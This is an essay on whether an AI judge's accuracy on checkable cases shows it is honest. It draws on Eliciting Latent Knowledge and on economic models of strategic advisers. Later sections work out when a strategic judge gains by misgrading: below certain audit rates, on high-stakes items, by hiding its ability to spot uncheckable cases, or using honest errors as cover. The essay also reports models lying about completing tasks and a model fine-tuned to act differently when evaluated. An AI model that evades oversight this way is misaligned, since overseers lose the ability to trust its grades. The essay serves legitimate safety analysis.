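# Accuracy on checkable cases as evidence that an AI judge is honest

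## What does it mean to check an AI judge against known answers?

An AI judge is a language model that grades, ranks or approves the output of another model. It reads a question, one or more responses and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, such as "correct", "response A is better" or "7 out of 10". Developers use judges because human graders are slow and costly, and because older automatic measures, which mostly count the words a response shares with a reference text, work poorly when a good answer can take many forms. Before relying on a judge, people usually compare a sample of its verdicts with answers they already know. A high score is the standard reason for trusting the judge's unchecked verdicts.

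Much of this grading goes into benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, where a wrong score misleads readers. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, three judges each score all 1,000 tasks for every model. The judges' average pass rates differ by only about three points, yet Claude Opus 4.7 ranks second under one judge and fifth under another. Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so a wrong reward teaches the model to repeat a mistake. *OSReward* (2026) compares 27 models as judges that supply these rewards. Each reads the last few steps of an agent's attempt to operate a computer and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

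Judges also review safety-relevant work. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested models as monitors that rate the severity of a coding agent's actions from 1 to 10. Such monitors look for problems like a leaked key or a file that the agent should not have deleted.

### The validation procedure

To validate a judge, researchers collect items whose correct grades, called the ground truth, were established independently of the judge. These items form a validation set, which researchers keep out of training. They run the judge on the items without showing it the grades and count how often its verdicts match. If the match looks good enough, the judge grades everything else. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used a judge for the usual reason, which is that nobody could label the full set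 by hand. An expert labelled 320 responses, and the judge labelled the full set. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of governments working on AI measurement, similarly advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *D3-Gym* while building a set of tasks for AI agents that analyse scientific data. They had 1,263 tasks whose reference programs ran without crashing, and they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge to identify and discard those whose output files were missing, empty or implausible. One author independently graded 52 outputs, and the judge agreed on 48 (92.3%). In all four disagreements, the judge rejected an output that the author accepted. After the judge's verdicts, 565 tasks remained.

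Moussa and colleagues conclude from 52 cases that their judge errs on the side of caution and keeps bad outputs out. Only some of those cases test whether it keeps bad outputs out, because the judge could have let one through only where the author had rejected the output. Their precision and recall figures imply that the author rejected only 21 or 22.

In mathematics and programming, answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. To build *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) started from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and coding problems, each with an answer key or an automatic test. They had GPT-4o, then a leading model, attempt each question several times, and kept those it got right only some of the time. They then paired right attempts with wrong ones to make 350 pairs. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so their style gives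 the judge little clue to which is correct. Because judges often favour the response in a particular position, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error.

The first scores were poor. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts, which Tan and colleagues describe as just slightly better than guessing. That is a little harsh, because a judge that flipped a coin separately for each order would score 25% under the two-order rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 75.4%.

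Those figures come from models released in 2024 and are now out of date. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran newer judges on the same 350 pairs, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both picked the correct response 93.1% of the time. They scored each pair in a single order, which is more lenient than the original rule, so the old and new numbers are not exactly comparable. But GPT-6's verdicts changed the least of any judge's when they reversed the order, so the stricter rule would probably lower its score only slightly.

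### Accuracy, kappa and calibration

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the ground truth. It misleads when most items deserve the same grade. D3-Gym reports an example from a separate test of scripts that a model wrote to pass or fail solutions. Scripts from a simple prompt failed all 424 solutions and still scored 86.1%, because 86.1% of the solutions were bad. Scripts from the team's own method scored only slightly higher, at 87.5%, even though they passed 66.1% of the good solutions.

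Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if each gave verdicts at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write bug-finding programs, the judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 556 of 600 items, an observed agreement of 0.927. The judge gave 334 positive verdicts and the humans 332. Two random graders with those rates would both give positive verdicts on 30.8% of items and both give negative verdicts on 19.8%, so chance agreement is 0.506, and kappa is (0.927 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.852. The D3-Gym output judge also has a kappa of 0.85. The scripts that failed everything have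 a kappa of exactly 0, and the team's better scripts about 0.52.

A single kappa can still mask large differences between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), judges voted on the safety of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority vote reached a kappa of 0.74 against the human consensus, but agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. Kappa also doesn't show which way a judge errs. Statisticians measure that with two rates, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines for judges: sensitivity, the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. The balance between the two kinds of error can decide which judge to use. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses a judge with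 a kappa of 0.715 instead of the one with the highest kappa, 0.726, because the top scorer wrongly failed items about three times as often as it wrongly passed them, while the chosen judge's errors were nearly balanced.

All these measures assume that the human labels are correct, but the labels may be wrong. Li and colleagues had a person re-examine items from HaluEval, a set of answers that judges must check against supplied evidence. Two judges had both been marked wrong on 26 of the re-examined items, but the evidence did not support the labels on 24 of those. Labels can also reward the wrong skill. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predictor using only surface features of a response reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of preferences between chatbot answers.

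A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so 80% of the grades it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone proves little about honesty. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge rates every one "70% likely correct". The judge is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the 30 bad answers. A judge that had identified all 30 could give the same ratings to conceal what it had found.

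Researchers also measure whether a judge is more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A judge that always reports 70% confidence therefore scores 0.5. On JudgeBench, Li and colleagues measured 0.907 for GPT-6. They also tested three other judges on 200 free-form responses with no reference text. These judges agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, though their average confidence was above 90%. Li and colleagues report an AUROC for one of the three, which scored 0.498.

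### Honesty and competence

An AI judge is honest if its grades report what it believes, whether or not those beliefs are true. "Belief" here is shorthand for what the model's own processing treats as true. The judge's competence depends on whether its beliefs are right.

One JudgeBench pair shows the difference between a failure of competence and a failure of honesty. The question asks how many bits a noisy channel can carry under a limit on its output power. One response applies the limit to the signal alone and gets 0.7925 bits. The other accounts for the noise first and gets 0.5, which is correct. A judge that prefers 0.7925 because it missed the mistake is honest but has failed in competence, while a judge that noticed the mistake and prefers 0.7925 anyway has failed in honesty. Either failure counts as one error on the validation set.

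To give a right verdict, a judge must both find the answer and report it, but much of the variation in JudgeBench scores seems to come from how well models find it. When Tan and colleagues asked models to solve the problems themselves, GPT-4o got 54.6% right, compared with 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.6%, compared with 64.3%. The rise from those scores to 93.1% is therefore good evidence that models have become more capable, but much weaker evidence about their honesty. Models do sometimes misreport what they have done. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, when given impossible coding tasks, lied about having completed them in 29% of samples.

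### Where checking stops

A checkable case is an item whose correct grade people can establish with reasonable effort, using an answer key, a test, a proof checker or reliable expert opinion. A case is uncheckable if they cannot do so when they must rely on the judge. To test D3-Gym's scripts, PhD students wrote and validated 50 scripts by hand, which took 175 hours, or three and a half hours each. At that rate, the full set of 565 tasks would take nearly 2,000 hours. The tasks are alike in kind, but the team had the resources to check only some of them. Whether a case is checkable therefore depends on the time and expertise available. A specialist with a free month can settle questions that an engineer who must approve a release tonight cannot.

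More resources do not always help. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates questions that more information would settle, such as a medical diagnosis awaiting tests, from those with no fixed answer, such as the merit of a piece of creative writing. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a more difficult group, "hard-to-supervise tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A right answer may exist, and experts will readily offer an answer, but their errors lean the same way, so hiring more experts does not cancel them out.

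Agreement figures are hard to interpret here. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge and a human expert reached a kappa of only 0.52 on one category of label, while two human experts reached 0.54. The judge agreed with an expert about as much as another expert did, but these figures don't show whether any of the three was right.

### From accuracy to honesty

People usually validate a judge on some items so that they can extend the result to similar ones. In a typical case, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and concluded that this "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale". This is ordinary sampling and often reasonable, but the new items need to resemble the old ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading judges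 averaged 89% accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of preferences between responses, and 68% on a set of preferences about safety. Who produced the work can also matter. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, held the judges fixed and found that they accepted failed software fixes more often when more capable agents had written them.

A much bolder inference is that a judge is honest on cases people cannot check because it was accurate on cases they could. This moves from checkable to uncheckable cases, and also from accuracy to honesty. Anyone who wants a judge's opinion on whether a new model is safe needs something like this inference because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see what it does. Automated safety research has so far mostly kept to checkable problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment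 Failures* (2026) describes AI agents working on ten known faults in models, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, and warns that the results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research.

The bolder inference is attractive because it would spare people the harder problem of establishing what an advanced model is aiming at. If they knew a judge was honest and competent, they might hope to ask it whether a safety argument holds, or whether its successor is dangerous, and act on the answer without first working out what the judge wants. But if the evidence of honesty is a good record on checkable cases, that record has to rule out a strategic judge, meaning one that picks its grades for their consequences and is accurate only where accuracy serves its aims. Otherwise, anyone who relies on the judge is still making an assumption about its aims.

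## Why can an honest and a dishonest judge earn the same score?

A record of correct grades is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest judge would probably have had a worse record. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known reason to think a dishonest judge might do just as well. The paper was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. It discusses models that answer questions about events people cannot see, and the argument is easiest to follow for those models before applying it to judges.

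### The vault and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system runs the building's machinery. It uses a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would record next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to human evaluators. Many sequences are too complicated for the evaluators to follow, so they have to judge by the footage. But swapping the diamond for a fake, or tampering with the camera, can also produce footage that looks good.

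A predictor that correctly forecasts footage of a fake diamond presumably represents the swap internally. Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't train the reporter directly on the cases that matter most, because they would often supply the wrong answers. They can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it keeps answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to represent what is happening, and translating that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

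At least two very different reporters would answer every easy case correctly. A *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's model of the world and puts it into human terms. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

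On the training cases people draw the right conclusion, so the two reporters give identical answers. Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how far its answers are from the desired ones. Identical answers have identical loss, so training on these cases does not favor either reporter. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person. If a robber has left a convincing fake on the pedestal, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

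### Wrong labels favour the simulator

That tie depends on perfect labels. If the person labelling the footage makes a mistake, a simulator can copy it and be marked right, while the translator is marked wrong for giving the true answer. Suppose 10 of 500 labels are wrong because people fall for the same trick each time. A translator that always gives the true answer scores 98% and a perfect human simulator scores 100%, so anyone who picks the higher scorer picks the simulator.

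Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a system "robustly capable" if it chooses the answers that earn the most reward in every situation, including situations outside its training. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a system can learn, then every robustly capable system is a simulator of the evaluator. This is not very surprising, since a system that always earns the evaluator's full approval has to copy the evaluator's mistakes. No real model is that capable, but the condition about patterns is useful because it separates mistakes a simulator can learn, such as graders' tendency to pass long, confident answers, from accidental errors it cannot predict.

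Christiano and colleagues thought people could probably control labelling errors. They suggested penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, using another AI to point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few items with an unusually large influence on training. Even so, they reckoned that a reporter that takes 10,000 examples to train can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The 24 unsupported HaluEval labels described earlier would exceed that rate in any set of fewer than 240,000 items.

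Some validation methods aim to select judges that resemble people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) proposes a "Turing Test for judges", which picks out models that judge like typical human annotators. A human simulator would be an ideal candidate. Some models in the benchmark agreed with the human consensus more closely than people usually agree with each other, which the paper says could mean either that they are more reliable or that they oversimplify subtle cases.

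However, current AI judges do not seem to copy human graders faithfully. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared groups of human and AI judges grading summaries, and found that groups that agreed on the quality of the summaries did not necessarily agree on which ones were hard to grade. This is some evidence that the AI judges were not purely simulating human graders, though an imperfect simulator would also find different summaries hard to grade.

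### From a reporter to a judge

In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an AI judge learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. The judge may have learned to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. A validation set graded by the same engineer, or an equally good one, cannot show which rule the judge learned.

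The argument is weaker in one respect for a judge than for the predictor in the vault. The predictor's forecasts come true, which shows that it knows what happened. But a judge may not know whether a safety argument holds, and then its mistake is one of competence. The worry about simulation applies when the judge has noticed something its graders would miss.

Instead of training a judge on graded examples, developers often take a general-purpose model, try several sets of instructions and keep the version with the best validation score. This puts less pressure on the model than training does, but like training, it cannot choose between candidates with equal scores. Developers have often already trained the general-purpose model on human feedback. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training optimises a model's work to look correct to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the kind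 people overlook.

A seemingly obvious remedy is to take labels from a better source than opinion, and Christiano and colleagues consider one. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the true labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who happens to think of 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer is now marked wrong.

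But a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would again match every label but still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to any human. Answer keys and proof checkers similarly expose a judge that copies a hasty grader, but not one that copies the best checking process available, because that process produced the labels. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person.

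### Three judges with one score

The table compares three judges that could all do well on the same validation set.

| Judge | What determines its grade | On checkable cases | On uncheckable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | What it believes about the work | Gives the correct grade | Gives its real opinion, which is right as far as its competence reaches |
| Human simulator | What a human evaluator would say | Gives the correct grade, because the evaluator is right | Gives the evaluator's grade, even where its own information shows the evaluator is wrong |
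| Strategic | What the grade will bring about | Gives the correct grade where accuracy serves its aims | Gives a correct or a false grade, whichever serves its aims |

Suppose the honest judge, the simulator and the strategic judge all review a program that an AI agent has written. If it contains a bug that a competent engineer would find, all three reject it. If it contains a flaw that all three notice but no available engineer would find, the honest judge rejects it and the simulator approves it. The strategic judge might do either. It might have no stake in this program and grade it honestly, so even a correct verdict on an uncheckable case would not prove that a judge is honest.

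Of the three, only the strategic judge needs an aim that could lead it to mislead anyone. The human simulator has learned to give every item the grade a person would give, whether or not anyone is testing it. It is dishonest only in that its grades do not report its beliefs. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. Even if a judge that simulated those physicists had concluded that the aether did not exist, it would have passed papers that assumed it, without meaning to mislead anyone. Proof that a judge has no hidden aims would therefore not rule out that it is a human simulator.

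### How much should a score move us?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It multiplies the odds that people gave before the test by a likelihood ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(score if the judge is honest) / P(score if the judge is strategic)

Suppose an honest judge would grade 97% of checkable cases correctly. An equally able strategic judge that does its best on those cases would also grade 97% correctly. The two are equally likely to get 485 out of 500 right, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the judge was strategic should still think so after the test. A larger test would measure the judge's accuracy more precisely but leave the 10% unchanged, because each extra item multiplies the ratio by 1. The same holds for a human simulator that is right as often as the honest judge.

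Now suppose the strategic judge is less careful. It sometimes shades a grade in the belief that nobody can check it, and turns out to be wrong about that, so its accuracy on checkable cases is 95%. Each correct grade now favours honesty slightly, by a factor of 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02. Each wrong grade counts against honesty by a factor of 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. If mistakes on different items are independent, 485 correct grades and 15 wrong ones give

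(0.97/0.95)^485 × (0.03/0.05)^15 ≈ 11.5

A 10% chance of a strategic judge means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of honesty. Multiplying by the ratio of 11.5 raises them to about 103 to 1, so the chance of a strategic judge falls to about 1%. This is a real gain, but it depends heavily on the exact score and the size of the test. With 480 correct instead of 485, the ratio would be 0.8 and the test would count slightly against honesty. With the same accuracy on a smaller test, 97 correct out of 100, the ratio would be only 1.6.

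The result also depends heavily on the assumption that strategic judges are careless in this way. Suppose the original 10% is split evenly between careless strategic judges with 95% accuracy and careful ones with 97%. After 485 correct grades out of 500, the chance that the judge is strategic falls only to 5.7%. However many more items people test, it will not fall below about 5.3%, because testing can rule out the careless strategic judges but can't distinguish the careful ones from honest judges.

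The same 485 correct grades are overwhelming evidence that the judge is not simply incompetent. They favour the 97% judge over one that gets 90% of cases right by about 86 million to 1, and over one that flips a coin between two verdicts by about 10^121 to 1. Validation sets are very good at catching incompetent judges, which is mostly what people built them for.

### Is it only a possibility?

Nothing so far proves that any real judge is a simulator or has aims of its own, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim to prove it. They describe their method as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a "breaker", who looks for any coherent scenario in which the proposal fails. A single such scenario defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely. In their scenario, the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by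 probabilities. Christiano and colleagues grant that a real model would be much messier.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives two main reasons for such strict rules. A method that works on human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving little time to find another. It would also be odd for a sound method to fail on an example as simple as the paper's, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie.

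These are good reasons for someone who wants a training method with a guarantee, but they are less useful to a developer who is deciding whether to rely on a judge next month and needs probabilities. Still, the point about scores holds even if dishonest judges are rare. If an honest and a dishonest judge would score the same, the score is not evidence that a judge is honest. Confidence in its honesty has to come from something else, such as knowledge of how training shapes models.

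In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that a test can verify a hypothesis about a model only if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of results. Otherwise, the test only narrows the possibilities to a class of models that behave alike when tested. Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that tests are useless, since they still rule out every model outside that class.

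In the same paper, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when a prompt with the same meaning left the signal out. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough, so such a model can exist. The experiment doesn't show that training produces one by accident, because Santos-Grueiro trained the behaviour in on purpose.

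The main theorem in Friedl and colleagues' paper has a similar gap. It covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If a training method is indifferent between robustly capable systems, it may produce a simulator of that evaluator instead of an honest system. Actual training methods are not indifferent, because they find some models far more readily than others that would fit the same data. The objection that training could produce a simulator therefore leads to the question of whether these methods find simulators or honest systems.

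### Is honesty simpler to learn?

There is a decent case that training would find the honest judge first, because a direct translator only has to specify where each human concept sits in the predictor's picture of the world, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that neural networks tend to learn simpler rules first, and experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model. If honest grading is the simple rule, a model might learn it despite some bad labels. But Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to survive. "Agree with the user" is also a simple rule, and it fits a lot of feedback from people who like being agreed with.

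Christiano and colleagues' main reply is that the translator's task grows with the predictor, while the simulator's does not. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, but the people in this imaginary world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. A reporter that translates has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and that information grows in proportion to the number of cells. A reporter that simulates needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator.

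For language models, I think the comparison is closer than either side suggests.

The report notes that a predictor will usually already contain a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could reuse. This is especially true of a model that learned from human writing, so it may need to learn little more to simulate a grader. But the same training gave it many human concepts, which should make honest translation easy to learn too. We can't tell from simplicity alone which of the two a language model would learn, and a later section covers experiments on what training produces.

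Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising slow reporters. A translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while a simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for each question. The penalty fails if human reasoning on the training cases is easy to compute, because simulating it then takes a fixed amount of computation, while translation takes more as the predictor grows. They could not rule out that a sufficiently demanding set of training cases would favour honesty.

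"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on what the predictor works out last, such as the final footage. A translator should not need the footage to know where the diamond is. But a skilled robber might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering succeeds, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not it is later stolen. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can therefore answer "safe" at that point without relying on the footage, avoiding the penalty.

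They still did not think the problem was hopeless. They wrote that it was no longer clear whether there was any fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

ARC then invited other people to try. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to deal with every counterexample ARC had published so far, but it didn't have to solve the problem. ARC went on to describe a further counterexample for each main family of winners, and acknowledged that some of these counterexamples needed extra pessimistic assumptions.

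One winning proposal builds on a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model made honest early in training will stay honest because each later change is small. The proposal is to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, keeping each reporter close to the last. ARC replied that a predictor may at some point acquire a fundamentally different way of making predictions. The reporter would then need a whole new set of translations, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be easier. The resulting reporter would be honest about some of the information in the predictor and simulate a person for the rest.

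Another idea was to train a model on verdicts from increasingly careful evaluators, label each verdict with the evaluator's level of care, and then ask for more care than any evaluator in the data had shown. ARC worried that the model might learn only what each real group of evaluators would say, and behave badly when asked about an imaginary one. Harris and colleagues later tried a similar method, describing the evaluator in each training example and an ideal evaluator at the end. In a small arithmetic test, this reduced how often the model wrongly agreed with users from about 48% to 22% on average, though in three of the nine training runs the model failed to learn the behaviour. Because people can check sums, the test doesn't settle ARC's worry about harder questions.

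Several entrants proposed training many reporters and trusting those that agree. ARC answered that this helps only if some of them are direct translators. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will agree with one another, and an honest reporter will look like the faulty one. A panel of AI judges trained on similar human grades would have the same weakness.

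## When would a judge with its own aims grade accurately?

The last section assumed that some strategic judges are careful enough to match an honest judge's score. Economists have studied when an adviser with its own aims would behave this way, mostly thinking of human advisers such as brokers, spies and consultants. In their models, such an adviser tells the truth when a lie would probably be discovered and the adviser still has something to lose. A validation set is designed so that lies would probably be discovered, which meets the first condition.

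### Friends and enemies

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers a listener who must repeatedly rely on an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round, the adviser knows a fact the listener needs and either reports it truthfully or lies about it. The listener acts on the report, learns the truth, and decides how far to trust the adviser next time. A friend and an enemy would give the same answer if asked about their motives, so the listener can judge the adviser only by the record of past reports.

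A friend always tells the truth. If an enemy lies, the listener recognizes it as an enemy as soon as the truth comes out and ignores it from then on. The enemy therefore does best to report truthfully until a matter is important enough to justify losing all its later influence.

Suppose a judge grades a long series of items, and a false grade is worth 1 to it on a routine item and 1,000 on an important one, such as the approval of a new model for release. About one item in 100 is important. If the first lie ends the judge's influence, lying on a routine item gains 1 and gives up the chance of 1,000 later. A patient judge with its own aims would therefore grade routine items honestly, 99 in a row on average, and lie on the first important one, so its record until then would be identical to an honest judge's.

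In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) analysed when governments should use deceptive resources such as double agents. He concluded that leaders tend to be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. The same could happen to people who rely on a judge, since a long run of correct routine grades would make them most confident just before a high-stakes grade.

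Even a listener who understands all this may learn nothing from good behaviour. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) give an example in which a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. An abler candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks he has a one-in-three chance of sharing its preferences. For a single appointment it would choose the safe candidate, because the abler one's expected value is only 1/3.

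With five appointments, the board hires the abler candidate for the first four. If he secretly prefers the other policy, he still follows the board's policy for three rounds, is equally likely to follow it or not in the fourth, and does what he likes in the fifth. After the first three rounds, the board still puts the chance that he shares its preferences at one in three, because he would have behaved the same way in either case. The likelihood ratio is again 1, but here the candidate's own interests make it so. The board first learns something about his preferences in the fourth round, when good conduct raises the chance to one in two.

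The board has no reason to regret the early appointments, because each gave it 1 instead of 0.5. A strategic judge could likewise be very useful for years on work where its aims favour accuracy.

### The audit arithmetic

Sobel's listener always learns the truth in the end. People who use AI judges check only some grades, and others they cannot check at all. Suppose that wrongly passing a piece of work gains the judge 1, and that being caught costs it 20. If p is the chance that someone checks the grade, misgrading pays when

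(1 − p) × 1 > p × 20

which means when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. At a 10% chance of a check, a false pass loses the judge 1.1 on average. At 2% it gains 0.58. Where no check is possible, p is zero and a false pass always gains 1, however large the penalty.

Every grade on a validation set gets checked, so a strategic judge that recognises the set, or even suspects it is being validated, would grade as accurately as it can. We should therefore expect a capable strategic judge to be perfectly accurate on checkable cases.

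The break-even chance of being checked is the gain from a false grade divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty, so it rises with the gain. If a false grade is worth 100 to the judge and the penalty is 20, people would have to check 83% of such grades to deter it. If the gain is 1,000 and the penalty stays the same, they would have to check 98%. An audit rate that deters false grades on routine work may therefore be too low to deter one when the judge is helping decide whether to approve a new model.

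A judge has more reason to grade honestly if it cannot tell which cases are checkable. Suppose people can check 40% of items and actually check one in five of those. The judge then faces an 8% chance of a check on every item. This is above the 4.8% threshold for a gain of 1, so it does best to grade honestly everywhere, including on the 60% of items that nobody could have checked.

But the judge doesn't need to be certain about an item to exploit it. At the same audit rate, the judge expects to gain by misgrading any item that it thinks has less than about a 24% chance of being checkable. If people check every checkable item, that threshold falls to 4.8%. Reading the question may be enough to estimate that chance, because a sum with a numerical answer looks nothing like an argument that a new model is safe. Disguising test items as ordinary work doesn't fully solve this problem, because the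 judge can exploit a plainly uncheckable case without knowing what tests look like.

A judge that could tell checkable cases from uncheckable ones would have a reason to hide that ability. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who leaves secret information unused for a while to seem ignorant, so that the target acts more openly.

The chance of a check can also depend on the grade itself. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that reports its confidence about a task, and a user who then either delegates the task or does it herself. If she does it herself, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded. Similarly, if a judge rejects good work and nobody uses it, nobody may ever learn that it was good, so people who look for the judge's errors only among the things that later went wrong will miss its false rejections.

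### Honest mistakes as cover

A check can reveal a wrong grade but not the reason for it, and honest judges also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is noisy, such as company insiders and market gurus. Because honest advisers are sometimes wrong, a false tip doesn't prove that an adviser is dishonest. A dishonest adviser can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

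An error is weaker evidence against a judge when honest judges also make mistakes. In Sobel's model a friend is never wrong, so one false report raises the probability that the adviser is an enemy to 100%. In the earlier figures, an honest judge gets 3% of checkable cases wrong and a careless strategic judge gets 5% wrong. By Bayes' rule, one wrong grade then raises the probability that the judge is strategic from 10% to only about 16%.

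Arghal and colleagues prove that in a two-round version of their game, always reporting honestly is not an equilibrium, because a strategic agent would gain by departing from it. If the user took the agent's honesty for granted, she would read every failure as an honest mistake. The agent could then overstate its confidence without hurting its reputation for honesty, so the user could no longer rely on the threat of that penalty as a reason to trust it.

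The developer therefore has to see a pattern of errors before punishing the judge, and that wait weakens the deterrent. Suppose the developer checks 100 grades and retires the judge at the first error. An honest judge with a 3% error rate would survive only about 5% of the time. If the developer instead retired the judge at eight errors, it would wrongly remove the honest judge only about 1% of the time. But it would also retire a strategic judge only 13% of the time if that judge skewed enough grades to raise its error rate from 3% to 5%.

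If the judge loses 20 only when it is retired, the two extra errors on checked grades give it an expected loss of about 2.3, or 1.2 each, instead of 20 each. Putting 1.2 in place of 20 in the earlier inequality raises the break-even chance of a check from 4.8% to about 46%. These numbers depend on the rule the developer picks, and a longer record would make the two judges easier to tell apart. Still, an audit rate that would be ample if every checked lie were recognized as a lie can be far too low when a wrong grade might also be an honest error.

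The penalty may also be hard to carry out. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines repeated advice where the listener has no other expert to turn to. The listener could threaten never to trust the adviser again after a lie. But once a lie has occurred, both sides may do better by starting afresh, and an adviser who foresees this has less to fear. The paper proves that any agreement that survives this temptation leaves the listener measurably worse off than the best outcome that an unbreakable threat could secure. A developer with only one model able to review its safety research would be similarly tempted to keep using it after a lie.

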